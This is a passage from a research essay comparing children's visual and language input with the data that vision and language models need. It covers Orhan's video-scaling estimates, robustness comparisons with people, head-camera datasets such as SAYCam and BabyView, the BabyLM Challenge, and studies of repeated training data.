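A child's data also differs from a model's because the child helps to select it. In MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI*, the cognitive scientist Laura Schulz emphasises curiosity and agency, and notes that toddlers try things nobody has suggested to them, such as putting clothespins on a cat. Frank observes that much of the speech children hear comes from exchanges they take part in, where adults often use simpler words and sentences. Caroline Rowland and colleagues likewise emphasise social and sensory cues over the volume of data, in a framework described in Technology Networks' *Toddlers still learn language faster than AI*.

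Choosing what to learn from can, in principle, greatly reduce the amount of data needed. Zheng and Meister mention the game of Twenty Questions, in which a player can identify one item among about a million by asking 20 well-designed yes-or-no questions. Checking the items one by one in random order would take about 500,000 tries on average. That is 25,000 times as many, which is not far from the data gap between a person and Llama 3.

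Children choose some of what they learn from, but an infant can't choose what the adults in the room talk about, and LENA's counts include conversations that have nothing to do with the child. Developers also choose data for models when they filter web pages or pick expert examples. No one has yet measured how much of the gap the child's choices explain.

People choose what to look at and explore, which affects whether a machine could learn as much from the same hours. It doesn't change the intake target, because the number of words and hours stays the same. Sharp vision covers only a few degrees around the centre of gaze, so a person sees a scene in detail by repeatedly deciding where to look. A head-worn camera records some of those decisions, because the wearer turns towards whatever is interesting. But a model that learns from the footage can't turn back for a second look or open a cupboard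 to see what is inside.

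## How much visual data current methods would need to match people

Estimates of how much video current methods would need to match human vision range from about two years to more than a billion years. Most of the spread comes from differences in model size and in the number of labelled photographs used alongside the video. The shortest estimate equals the amount of video uploaded to YouTube in about 40 minutes, while the longest exceed all the video on the web.

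### Orhan's experiment

Orhan wanted footage that resembles what a person sees, which meant long, unbroken recordings, preferably egocentric. About half of his 1,301 hours are egocentric, with about 500 hours from head cameras worn by three small children and about 170 from adults cooking or going about their day. The other 640 hours are feature films, which he included because people also watch films.

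Both of his algorithms are self-supervised, meaning they learn from the video without labels. The first, temporal classification, cuts the footage into 16,279 episodes of just under five minutes and trains a network to identify which episode a frame came from. When the camera wearer turns her head, almost every pixel changes, so the network does better if it responds to what stays the same, such as the objects in the room. The second, DINO, makes differently cropped and recoloured versions of one frame and trains a network to produce similar outputs for all of them.

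Orhan trained both algorithms on the full dataset and on continuous stretches of 10%, 1% and 0.1% of it, the shortest lasting 1.3 hours. He tested the networks on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, including more than a hundred breeds of dog. He measured top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct category is among the network's five highest-ranked.

Orhan took 90% accuracy as the human level and also reported results for 95%. His figure for human accuracy comes from an earlier experiment with two trained annotators, who could consult 13 labelled examples of each category. One had an error rate of 5.1% and the other 12.0%. Two people are a weak basis for estimating human accuracy, and one of them scored below 90%.

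A network trained only on video hasn't learned category names, so it needs some labelled photographs before anyone can test it. In *few-shot testing*, Orhan retrained the whole network on about 1% of ImageNet's training set, or 13 labelled photographs per category, the same number the annotators had. He repeated the test with 2%. In *linear probing*, he left the network unchanged and added one new layer, which he trained on all 1.3 million labelled photographs. Linear probing measures how useful the network's features are, but it's a poor comparison with people because the annotators had only 13,000 labelled examples.

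For each test he fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of hours and extended it to 90%:

| Test | Temporal classification, years of video (95% interval) | Doublings from 1,301 hours | DINO, years of video | Doublings from 1,301 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot, 1% of labels | 0.9 million (0.2 to 6.7 million) | 22.5 | 1.4 billion | 33.1 |
| Few-shot, 2% of labels | 6,400 (900 to 90,900) | 15.4 | 2.3 million | 23.9 |
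| Linear probe, all labels | 3.9 (1.5 to 13.6) | 4.7 | about 1,000 | 12.7 |

These estimates are in years of continuous video. Someone who sleeps eight hours a day would need 1.4 million years, instead of 0.9 million, to see as much. For 95% accuracy, the estimate rises from 0.9 million years to 4.5 million. DINO's estimates are even less certain. A standard refit of its published results with 1% of the labels gives an interval from about 16 million to 1 trillion years.

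The intervals also assume that the line stays straight, which Orhan doubts. He expects returns to diminish as accuracy approaches the human level, which would make the true figures larger. Temporal classification also did badly on the 1.3-hour subset, with 21% accuracy compared with DINO's 29%, and this made its line steeper. Refitting the line without that subset raises the estimate from 0.9 million years to about 16 million, or four more doublings. The difference between the two algorithms may therefore be due more to the smallest subset than to which would learn better from a very large amount of video.

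### The effect of labels

Doubling the number of labelled photographs reduced the video required to reach 90% accuracy by a factor of 140 for temporal classification and about 600 for DINO. The extra 13 photographs per category raised temporal classification's accuracy on the full dataset by 12 points, from 43% to 55%. Accuracy rises 7 points with each tenfold increase in video, so gaining those 12 points from video alone would have taken about 50 times as much. Accuracy also rises slightly faster with added video when 2% of the labels are used, which further reduces the video needed to reach 90%.

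This matters for the comparison with people because the annotators had seen far more than 13 labelled dogs in their lives, through parents naming things for them and picture books with labels. Orhan considers this a serious problem with his estimate and suggests testing people on categories they don't already know. It is hard to know how many labelled photographs would make the test fair, so neither 0.9 million years nor 6,400 years can be treated as the definitive target.

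Orhan notes that the network he used for temporal classification reaches 94.5% without any video when trained in the ordinary way on ImageNet's 1.3 million labelled photographs. His video contained 23 million frames. On this test, a method that learns from labelled photographs passed the human level with far less data than a leading developer now uses. The large numbers apply to a method that has to learn almost everything from unlabelled video.

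### From years of video to the stock of images

The doubling formulas can turn Orhan's estimate into a date. At his five frames a second, 0.9 million years of video is 1.4 × 10¹⁴ frames. The 2022 estimate of the stock of images was 4.36 trillion, so the target is about 33 times the stock:

log₂(1.4 × 10¹⁴ / 4.36 × 10¹²) ≈ 5 doublings

5 doublings × 8.9 years ≈ 45 years

If the stock kept growing at about 8% a year, it would contain as many images as the method needs in about 2067. The other few-shot estimates give very different dates:

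| Estimate | Frames needed | Multiple of the 2022 stock | Doublings required | Years at 8.14% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal classification, 1% of labels | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 33 | 5.0 | 45 |
| Temporal classification, 2% of labels | 1.0 × 10¹² | 0.23 | −2.1 | already passed |
| DINO, 1% of labels | 2.2 × 10¹⁷ | 51,000 | 15.6 | 138 |
| DINO, 2% of labels | 3.6 × 10¹⁴ | 83 | 6.4 | 57 |

Reaching a constant target would probably take longer than 45 years, because Villalobos and colleagues expect the stock's growth to slow to 1% a year by 2100. If people kept adding as many images each year as they did in 2022, a 33-fold increase would take nearly 400 years.

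Other reasonable assumptions bring the date closer. The newer count of 14.3 trillion photographs in 2025 leaves a tenfold gap, which would take about 24 years to close at 10% growth. If the method learned as much from each hour at one frame a second as at five, the target would fall to 6.5 times the 2022 stock, also about 24 years away. But most photographs are private, and for a developer limited to the 136 billion images in Google's index, the target is about 1,000 times the supply, which would take 10 doublings to reach.

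All these dates depend on counting a photograph and a frame of video as equal, but a photograph is probably worth many frames on this task. Web photographs are much more varied than frames of one person's surroundings, and photographers usually put the object near the middle. ImageNet also consists of photographs from the web, so a model trained on web photographs has been trained on images much like those in the test.

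Video has advantages too. Temporal classification depends on seeing the same things in many frames of an episode, so it could not use unrelated photographs. Some frames are also more useful than others. In *Toddlers’ Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self‐Supervised Object Learning*, researchers cropped head-camera video to the area around where a toddler was looking. Models trained on these crops learned to recognise particular objects from different angles after a single 12-minute play session, while models trained on what adults looked at did significantly worse. The researchers point out that toddlers look at an object for longer while holding it, and often turn it around. The result suggests that the choice of frames can matter as much as their number, although telling apart a few objects is much easier than sorting photographs into 1,000 categories.

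The 45-year figure therefore deserves little weight as a forecast. The target is also unlikely to stay the same for that long, and Orhan lowered it within two years.

### Larger models and sharper images

The 2021 experiment varied only the amount of video. For *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity*, Orhan also varied model size and image resolution. He had 4,971 hours of video, about three-quarters of it from Ego4D, a collection of head-camera recordings by 923 people. He kept one frame per second, or over 17 million frames in total.

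His new algorithm, the masked autoencoder, hides 80% of the patches in an image and trains a network to fill them in. The network's main part processes only the visible patches, so Orhan could afford larger models and sharper images on an academic budget. It also needs little artificial cropping and recolouring, which keeps the training images closer to what a person sees. He trained 78 models with 22 million to 633 million parameters, on anything from half an hour of video to the full dataset, and fitted this formula to their accuracy:

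accuracy = (a₁ log n + b₁) × (a₂ log d + b₂) × (a₃ log r + b₃)

Here n is the amount of video, d is the number of parameters and r is the number of pixels in each image. The a's and b's are constants estimated from the results. Because the three terms multiply, a larger model or a sharper image makes each additional hour of video more valuable, whereas in the 2021 formula the gain from ten times more video was fixed.

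| Scale | Video, years | Parameters | Image size, pixels | Top-5 accuracy, 1% of labels | Top-5 accuracy, 2% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model trained | 0.6 | 0.6 billion | 476 × 476 | 59.8% | 71.4% |
| Twice the scale, projected | 1.2 | 1.3 billion | 672 × 672 | 71.8% | 83.1% |
| Four times the scale, projected | 2.3 | 2.5 billion | 952 × 952 | 83.5% | 93.6% |

The claim that 20,000 hours (2.3 years) of video could be enough rests on the projected 93.6%. That projection requires only two doublings of the video, but it also uses 2% of the labels. With the 13 photographs per category that the annotators had, the projection is 83.5%, still below the human level. The 2.3 years should therefore be compared with the 2021 estimates for 2% of the labels, which were 6,400 years for temporal classification and 2.3 million years for the other algorithm. These estimates have fallen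 about 2,800-fold and a million-fold, respectively. Comparing 2.3 years with 0.9 million years exaggerates the progress on temporal classification.

Most of the reduction seems to come from larger models and sharper images. When Orhan took his smallest model at the lowest resolution and extrapolated only the amount of video, he again got 1 million to 100 million years, so the new algorithm and additional footage had not lowered the estimate by themselves. But the improvement requires more computation. Running four times as many frames, each with four times as many patches, through a model four times as large takes at least 64 times the computation of his largest run.

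This projection extends much less far beyond the data than the one from 2021, which extended a line across more than six orders of magnitude. Errors would still have to fall a long way, from 28.6% to 6.4%. The evidence on resolution is particularly limited because Orhan tried only three image sizes, two of them nearly the same, and used the larger two with only one model.

The formula also sets no upper limit on accuracy. Because it multiplies three rising terms, each doubling of all three adds at least as much accuracy as the previous doubling. With 2% of the labels, going from twice to four times the scale adds 10.5 points, so the formula would predict accuracy above 100% after one more doubling. Actual accuracy has to level off at some point, and could well do so before 90%. Two alternative formulas gave Orhan broadly similar projections, which makes the predictions for the next doubling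 or two somewhat more credible.

If the projection is roughly right, the supply of data is not an obstacle to human-level recognition on this test. The people who recorded Ego4D contributed about four hours of video each. At that rate, the 15,000 hours Orhan lacked would take about 3,800 more volunteers. Someone could collect that much video in a single project without waiting for the web to grow.

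### What models learn from web photographs

People can recognise objects in sketches, silhouettes and noisy pictures, which is harder than recognising them in clear photographs. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of images altered in such ways. The people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as chair or dog, making 85,120 choices in total.

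Larger training datasets improved the models' accuracy on altered images more than any change in design. Models trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs mostly fell short of people, but several trained on 14 million to 940 million images matched or beat them. One that beat the human average, a vision transformer, was trained on only 14 million. Training without labels gave no general advantage. Three of the eight self-supervised models did unusually well on some distortions, but Geirhos and colleagues found that models trained with labels did equally well when their training used the same cropping and recolouring.

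Orhan tested his video-trained networks on the same 17 tests, where people average 72.3%. Temporal classification reached 29% and DINO 26%. He extrapolated that temporal classification would need 33 million years of video to match people, with an interval from 1.4 million to 2.5 billion years. His estimate for DINO was over a trillion years, because a thousandfold increase in video had improved its accuracy by less than 4 points. Giving the networks extra labels hardly helped this time.

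At five frames a second, 33 million years of video contains some 370 million times as many images as the 14 million the vision transformer learned from. Both methods aimed for the same level of performance in the same year. The choice between labelled photographs and unlabelled video therefore matters more than any plausible growth of the web. The stock of images passed the labelled-photograph target of 14 million long ago, and the 2022 estimate is about 18 doublings above it.

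The projections from 2023 are much better but still fall short of people. Orhan projected 70.6% accuracy on the altered images, just under the human average, with 25 times the video, parameters and pixels of his largest run. This scenario uses 2% of ImageNet's labels and 14.2 years of continuous video, which a person awake for 16 hours a day would take 21 years to see. If those labels are replaced with only the 321 practice images Orhan used to copy the human procedure, the projection is 45%.

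Matching people's accuracy doesn't mean seeing as they do. Geirhos and colleagues also measured whether models and people make mistakes on the same pictures:

error consistency = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two observers agree on a picture when both get it right or both get it wrong. If each is right 90% of the time, they would agree on 82% of pictures by chance. If they agree on 88%, their error consistency is 0.33, which is the 6 points above chance divided by the 18 points possible. Models trained on more data made more human-like errors on five of the 17 sets, including sketches and silhouettes. On the other 12, greater accuracy did not make their errors more human-like. A data target based on accuracy alone can therefore be far too low for human-like vision, which more data of this kind may never produce.

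### Rare objects

The tests by Geirhos and colleagues use 16 common categories, such as dogs and chairs, and the web has an enormous number of photographs of these. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied how models perform on less common things. They listed 4,029 concepts from existing tests and counted how often each one appears in both an image and its caption in five datasets, the largest with about 400 million captioned images. They then compared these counts with the performance of 34 models trained on such data.

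Performance rose linearly with the logarithm of the count, the same relation Orhan assumed for hours of video. This pattern held after the researchers removed the 50 million training images most similar to the tests, and also in models trained entirely on synthetic data.

This relation means that rare objects take a lot of data to learn, because over two-thirds of the concepts are almost absent from the datasets. The proportions are also similar across datasets, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.97, even though their creators filtered the images differently. Collecting more of the web in the usual way will therefore reproduce the same imbalance on a larger scale. Ten times as many examples of a rare snake would require ten times as many images of everything. At 8% growth, the stock takes 29 years to grow tenfold, which would raise accuracy by one more fixed step.

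Udandarao and colleagues tested models directly on rare concepts, using 130,000 photographs of 290 of the least frequent ones, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Forty models scored up to 20 points lower on these photographs than on ImageNet. Some of that drop may not be due to rarity, since a tropical kingbird looks much like other kingbirds and would be hard to identify even with plenty of examples. Among the larger models, each additional point on ImageNet went with about 1.6 additional points on the rare concepts, which suggests that the gap narrows as models improve.

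The researchers found about 450 test photographs for each concept on the web. Developers could search for rare objects in the same way instead of relying on a general crawl to collect enough of them. The need for exponentially more data applies to datasets that keep the web's proportions, but developers can choose different proportions.

### Comparisons with adults and children

Geirhos and colleagues could not rule out that the best models of 2021 had already trained on the kinds of distortion in the test, because datasets taken from the web contain many blurred, noisy and badly compressed pictures. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced six distortions that hardly ever occur on the web. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of small photographs, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines. Nineteen people and 58 models then sorted the distorted pictures into 16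 categories.

The best models did about as well as the best people on three of the distortions, including the mosaics and the vertical lines, and far better on the other three, which included stickers and geometric shapes placed over the pictures. People beat every model on the strongest version of the lines. The comparison favours the models somewhat, because it takes the best of 58 models and the best of 19 people for each distortion. Many of the models had also trained on ImageNet, the source of the photographs. But Li and colleagues gave people 2.5 seconds per picture, so hurried viewing is a less likely explanation than it was in 2021.

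Error consistency between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older models. Li and colleagues think the best models use many cues at once, probably including the background. The study included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, so its results are more likely to understate than overstate what machines can do in 2026.

Small children match or beat many models after seeing much less visual data. In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023) tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 on distorted pictures. Four- to six-year-olds recognised fewer objects than adults even in clear pictures, largely because they didn't yet know some of the categories. They recognised 36% of clocks, for example, while adults recognised 97%. But noise reduced their accuracy by about the same proportion as adults',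 and they coped with it better than models trained on ImageNet.

Huber and colleagues counted each fixation, when the eye rests on one spot, as an image. At about three fixations per waking second, a person takes in 779 million images by the age of 13 to 15. SWAG, the model closest to that age group in accuracy on distorted pictures, had processed 7.2 billion, in two passes through 3.6 billion images. By this count the gap is about ninefold, or 3.2 doublings. Counting only one image a second, because successive fixations show much the same thing, would widen it to nearly 30-fold.

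Either gap is tiny compared with Orhan's. The main difference is again the training material, since SWAG learned from varied web photographs instead of one person's surroundings. Huber and colleagues also stress that their estimate is rough and that people choose where to look. A method that can use web photographs seems to need a few billion images to match human performance. That is more than a person takes in by adolescence, but about a thousandth of the 2022 stock.

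A 2025 experiment with even younger children fits this ordering. *Fast and robust visual object recognition in young children* reports that children as young as 3 can identify objects in pictures shown for a tenth of a second. Temple University (2025) reports that the 3- to 5-year-olds in the study outperformed the best vision models available, except those with more visual experience than a person could ever have.

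## Models trained on a child's share of sights and words

Researchers have trained models on amounts of data at or below the intake target to find out how much a machine can learn from a child's share. They can match the number of words a child hears but not yet the amount a child sees, because the most widely used recordings cover only about 2% of a child's waking hours.

### What one child's video teaches a network

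Most of these vision experiments use SAYCam, head-camera video from three small children known as S, A and Y. According to *BabyVLM-V2* (2025), the families recorded for about two hours once a week while the children were roughly 6 to 32 months old. In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2023), Orhan and Lake trained general-purpose networks on each child's video separately, using three self-supervised algorithms, including DINO. The networks had almost no built-in knowledge of objects or space.

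They tested the networks on nine tasks, such as naming objects, recognising places and marking which pixels belong to an object. For most tasks they used linear probing, which trains one extra layer with labels. They expressed each score as a percentage of what a network of the same design achieved after training on all 1.28 million ImageNet photographs:

| Training data | Average score relative to full ImageNet |
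|---|---|
| ImageNet, all photographs | 100 |
| Short YouTube clips, 200 hours | 74.5 |
| All three children, 472 hours | 70.2 |
| ImageNet, 10% of photographs | 69.7 |
| Child S, 194 hours | 69.7 |
| Child A, 141 hours | 66.5 |
| Adult head cameras (Ego4D), 200 hours | 65.6 |
| Child Y, 137 hours | 64.5 |
| No training | 18.6 |

An untrained network already scores 18.6, so a score of 70 makes the gain from training on Child S's video look larger than it is. The video took the network about 63% of the way from no training to full ImageNet training.

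*Learning visual cognition from children's visual experiences* (Aw, Lee and colleagues, 2025) argues that using labels to train the last layer weakens claims about what a child's experience can teach. For the ImageNet test, that layer learned from 1.28 million labelled photographs, which toddlers don't have. But the untrained network was given the same labelled photographs, so most of the 69.7 must come from the video. Aw and colleagues also point out that such studies test perception, not visual reasoning, and the nine tasks don't answer that objection.

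The networks learned some categories without any labels. When Orhan and Lake averaged a network's responses to each kind of object in ImageNet, the averages for different kinds of dog were close together, as were those for different kinds of vehicle. The networks could also roughly locate objects without having been shown where they were, though they often missed small objects or included part of the surface behind a larger one.

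The models also relied too much on the background. Networks trained on small subsets of ImageNet had the same weakness, so Orhan and Lake suggest that a learner may need to see objects against many backgrounds. In another test, a model trained on child S's video was given the top half of a picture to complete. It usually continued the colours, textures and rough outlines correctly, but it could not draw convincing legs on a dog.

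### Children's video compared with other images

A model trained on Child S's video did about as well as one trained on a tenth of ImageNet. At five frames a second, the 194 hours of video contain 3.5 million frames, and a tenth of ImageNet is 128,000 photographs, so it took about 27 frames to match one photograph. The comparison favours photographs because most of the nine tests use them.

The 45-year estimate for Orhan's 2021 method counted a frame and a photograph as equal. At 27 frames per photograph, his target of 1.4 × 10¹⁴ frames becomes about 5 trillion photographs, close to the 2022 stock. The date therefore depends heavily on the kind of image, although this exchange rate comes from a small experiment and may not hold at that scale.

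Variety probably explains part of the difference. The YouTube clips, which show many people and activities, gave the best result of any video, but their lead over child S's video was under 5 points, with standard errors of 7 to 8 points. Adding the other two children's video to S's raised the score by only half a point. More video does help over a wider range of amounts. *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective* (2024) trained models on 0.194 to 194 hours of video from child S, and the models recognized actions better when trained on more of it.

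A newer collection, BabyView, includes more children. *The BabyView dataset* (Long, Sparks and colleagues, 2024) introduced it with 493 hours of video and found that models improved when trained on more of the video but still performed relatively poorly. By 2025 the collection had grown to 863 hours from 31 children. *EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026) compared networks trained on this larger version with networks trained on three other datasets, using frame counts within the same order of magnitude. On object recognition, networks trained on curated photographs scored about 66%, those trained on instructional videos 55%, and those trained on adult or child head-camera video 51% to 53%.

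Some researchers think a child's view is especially good for learning. Tsutsui and Crandall (2021), in *Reverse-engineer the Distributional Structure of Infant Egocentric Views*, filmed children and parents playing with 24 toys. The children's views were more varied than the parents', and this kind of variety produced better image classifiers. Larger comparisons don't show a clear advantage. Child S's video did slightly better than the same amount of adult video, but Y's did slightly worse, and BabyView came slightly behind adult video in Lin and colleagues' tests. Children may get better views of the objects they play with, but a random hour of their video hasn't been more useful than an adult's.

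### Learning what words refer to

A child also hears people talk about what is in view. *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning* (Vong and Lake, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Vong and colleagues that used 61 hours of child S's video with transcribed speech. One network turned each frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for each utterance. Training made the two lists similar when the frame and utterance came from the same moment, and different otherwise. If people often say "ball" when a ball is in view, the word and the object end up with similar lists.

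To test the model, the researchers gave it a word and four pictures from child S's surroundings. It chose the right picture 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. OpenAI's CLIP, which trained on 400 million captioned images, scored 66.7%. The two scores are close mainly because some of the test's categories, such as "floor" and "hand", are ambiguous in these pictures.

Vong and Lake repeated the experiment with all three children, using software to transcribe the speech. A model trained on the original videos of S with the new transcripts scored 56.9%. One trained on entirely different videos of S scored 57.1%, so the model had not just memorised particular scenes. Training on all of S's videos, about 3.5 times the original data, gave 63.2%. On a new test with 41 categories, the best models for S, Y and A scored 51%, 49% and 43%.

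The models did much worse when Vong and Lake showed them objects on plain white backgrounds rather than in the home. Those trained on S scored 36% to 37%, and those trained on A and Y scored about 30% and 28%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

Vong and Lake suggest that the children's results differ because their recordings have different numbers of moments when speech clearly matches the picture. S's recordings have 9,320 of these, Y's have 3,514 and A's have 3,223. Three children are too few to settle whether this explanation is right, but it doesn't fit their results very well. S has nearly three times as many of these moments as Y but led by only 2 points on the 41 categories, while A has almost as many as Y and trailed by 6.

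Lin and colleagues tested the idea more directly. They used an existing model to score how well each picture fits the words that go with it, then shuffled the pairs and scored them again. If the two sets of scores look alike, the speech says little about what is in view. Their measure of the match runs from 0, for no difference between the two sets, to 1. They trained two kinds of model on each dataset, one that matches words with pictures, as in the 2024 experiment, and one that writes captions. In the test, guessing scores 50%:

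| Training data | Match between words and pictures | Matching model | Captioning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyView | 0.012 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Adult head cameras | 0.017 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional videos | 0.193 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned photographs | 0.916 | 66.5% | 61.9% |
| Captioned photographs, 75% of captions shuffled | not given | 61.2% | 50.9% |
| Captioned photographs, all captions shuffled | not given | 48.8% | 49.4% |

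The models learned much more from captioned photographs than from about the same amount of data from a child's recordings. Shuffling the captions while keeping everything else the same showed that the match between words and pictures matters. Other things seem to matter too, because even with three-quarters of the captions wrong, the matching model did better than it did on any video. Captions name what is in the picture, while the average utterance in BabyView is only five words long.

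The near-chance results on BabyView don't necessarily contradict Vong and Lake's, because the tests differ. Vong and Lake mostly tested common nouns in pictures from the children's homes, while Lin and colleagues included rare words, grammar and cartoons. A model trained on one child's life can apparently learn to pick out a ball in a familiar room without learning much about balls elsewhere.

### Language models with 100 million words

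The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, limits teams to training a language model on 100 million words of text. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) explains that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12, which the organisers rounded up to set the limit. A smaller version of the contest allows 10 million words, about what a child hears in the first two to five years.

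The text is only partly what a child would hear. About 56% is transcribed or scripted speech, and film subtitles alone make up 31%. Speech addressed to children makes up about 5%, because fewer than 10 million words of it exist in transcribed form.

The overall score combines three kinds of test. BLiMP tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a nearly identical pair, and a short supplement covers questions and dialogue. GLUE tests understanding, for example whether one sentence follows from another, after extra training on each task. MSGS tests whether a model tends to learn grammatical or superficial rules. In its training examples, a grammatical rule, such as "the sentence contains an adjective", gives the same answer as a superficial one, such as "the sentence contains the word *the*". New sentences then show which rule the model learned, with 1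 for always following the grammatical rule and −1 for always following the superficial one.

| Model | Training text | BLiMP | GLUE | MSGS | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 2 trillion tokens | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Contextualizer | 100 million words | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Best baseline | 100 million words | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
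| ELC-BERT | 10 million words | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| Best baseline | 10 million words | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

ELC-BERT, the 2023 winner at both sizes, beat Llama 2 overall after training on about 16,000 times less text (14 doublings). The best models came within about 3 points of people on BLiMP, a test of English grammar. The amount of text a model needs to match people on grammar may therefore be close to the amount a child takes in.

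The result doesn't show that 100 million words are enough to match Llama 2 in general. Without the MSGS test, Llama 2 would have been ahead of ELC-BERT overall. The organisers also removed test examples with words that were missing or very rare in the 10-million-word text, so the tests did not cover most of what a larger model learns about the world. On GLUE, Llama 2 saw only a few examples in its prompt, while the small models had extra training on each task.

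### Architecture, repetition or choice of text

In the 2023 contest, better methods more than made up for having a tenth of the text. ELC-BERT scored 0.66 after training on 10 million words, while the best baseline scored 0.60 after training on 100 million. Part of the gain came from ELC-BERT's architecture, which is based on LTG-BERT, a model that combines several earlier improvements to the standard design. ELC-BERT also lets each layer use the output of all previous layers.

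ELC-BERT also made far more passes through its training text than the baselines did. It made over 450 passes through the 100 million words and over 2,000 through the 10 million, compared with 20 for the baselines. Counting repeats, that comes to about 45 billion and 20 billion words of training text. Warstadt and colleagues think the architecture mattered a great deal, but every model based on LTG-BERT had trained for many passes, so the contest couldn't separate the effect of the architecture from that of repetition. ELC-BERT met the intake target only if repeated text doesn't count.

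Contextualizer's developers cut its training text into chunks and combined them in new ways 40 times, which worked better than 40 passes through the same samples.

The organisers have since limited repetition. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) gives the current limit as ten passes through the data, with no limit on computation. The 2025 winner on the 10-million-word language tests was again a masked model, which learns to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. It changed which words it hid as training went on. Other strong entries combined masking with next-word prediction. Masked models also did well in Chinese. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) describes a contest among 18 teams in which models that read in both directions won all three tracks, although a next-word model came third overall.

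The choice of text seems to matter less. Thirteen of the 31 teams in 2023 tried a curriculum, such as starting with short or simple sentences, and most found no consistent improvement. Cutting the text into shorter pieces often helped. Since the 2024 round, teams have also been allowed to build their own text collections within the word limits, under rules set out by Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *[Call for Papers] The 2nd BabyLM Challenge*.

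Lin and colleagues' experiment allows a rough comparison of the effects of training method and training text. On language tests where guessing would score 50%, a masked model trained on BabyView's transcripts scored 72.4% and a next-word model trained on the same transcripts scored 58.8%, a difference of 13.6 points. Training the masked model on text from instructional videos instead raised its score to 77.9%, a gain of 5.5 points, some of which may come from the longer utterances in those videos. It isn't clear that the advantage of masked models extends to writing text, which is what most large language models are for.

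### What the recordings leave out

Child S's 194 hours of video come from a two-year period. At 12 waking hours a day, the child was awake for about 8,800 hours, so the camera recorded about 2% of them. Matching what a child has seen by age 4 or 5 would take about 100 times as much video, or 6.6 doublings. The three families are also unusual because each child's main caregiver was a psychologist.

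A head camera shows roughly where a child is looking. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) reports that 80% of children's gaze falls within 20 degrees of the centre of the head-camera image. Sharp vision covers just a few degrees. SAYCam's pictures are also only 640 by 480 pixels, and are often blurred or dark. According to *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025), BabyView's camera has better sound and a taller field of view, so it's more likely to capture what people are talking about. But the software that transcribes the speech makes about 35 errors for every 100 words.

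None of the recordings include touch or the child's sense of moving and acting. But Orhan and Lake's networks had an advantage that a child may lack, because they were trained on each frame many times, with different cropping and colours.

### Three readings of the remaining gap

In *How much human-like visual experience do current SSL algorithms need*, a poster about his 2021 experiment, Orhan lists three possible explanations for why machines need more data than people. Small changes to current algorithms might be enough to close the gap, or learners might need a body and several senses, or stronger built-in assumptions about the world.

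The evidence for better algorithms is strongest in language, where a new design and more repetition outweighed a tenfold difference in text. It's weaker for learning what words refer to. Vong and Lake tried three versions of their model and found little difference, and both of Lin and colleagues' models stayed near chance on BabyView. Lin and colleagues still suspect the algorithms are the problem, because infants succeed with similar input. But infants also have everything the camera misses, so their success doesn't prove that an algorithm could learn as much from the video alone. The researchers have opened a competition in which models may train only on BabyView, which should be a better test.

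Adding other senses has not helped so far. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) reports that no entry using images as well as text beat the organisers' baselines, and that no entry that learned through interaction beat the best text-only models. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, training on pictures and words together usually didn't improve the model's language, and often made it worse. These results count against simply adding pictures to text, but they are little evidence about whether having a body helps, since none of the models could move or touch anything. The evidence from children is also incomplete. *Consensus Paper*, which argues that children learn language through physical and social experience, acknowledges that most studies use artificial tasks with single words, and that the effects haven't been shown in younger children.

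Orhan and Lake's results weaken the case for built-in assumptions, because general-purpose networks learned to group and roughly locate objects without any. The networks had trouble with backgrounds and fine detail. Built-in assumptions might solve these problems, but more varied video might too.

Results on MSGS support a similar argument for language. Earlier work had found that models like RoBERTa, a widely used masked model, needed over a billion words of training before they generalised by grammatical rules rather than superficial ones. ELC-BERT and Contextualizer clearly did so after training on 100 million words, not counting repeats, and neither had any grammar built in. Several teams tried to build linguistic structure into their models, for example with designs biased towards tree-structured sentences, but no such design won a track.

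## Experiments on more data against better data

ELC-BERT, the BabyLM winner, made hundreds of passes through its small collection of text. A developer who runs out of web text could do the same, or could train a larger model, choose better text, or use a model to generate more. Experiments have measured how much data each method saves, and most of the savings are between one and four doublings. The gap between a person's words and Llama 3's training data is 15.8 doublings.

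### What a repeated token is worth

In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues trained language models with up to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens, some of them repeated. They held computation fixed and varied how much of the text was new. One model might process a dataset once, while another processed half of it twice or a quarter of it four times. Four passes over the same text gave almost the same loss as using only new text. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises the results as showing worthwhile gains up to about 16 passes and none after about 40.

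The researchers fitted a formula for the amount of new text that repeated text can replace:

D′ = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

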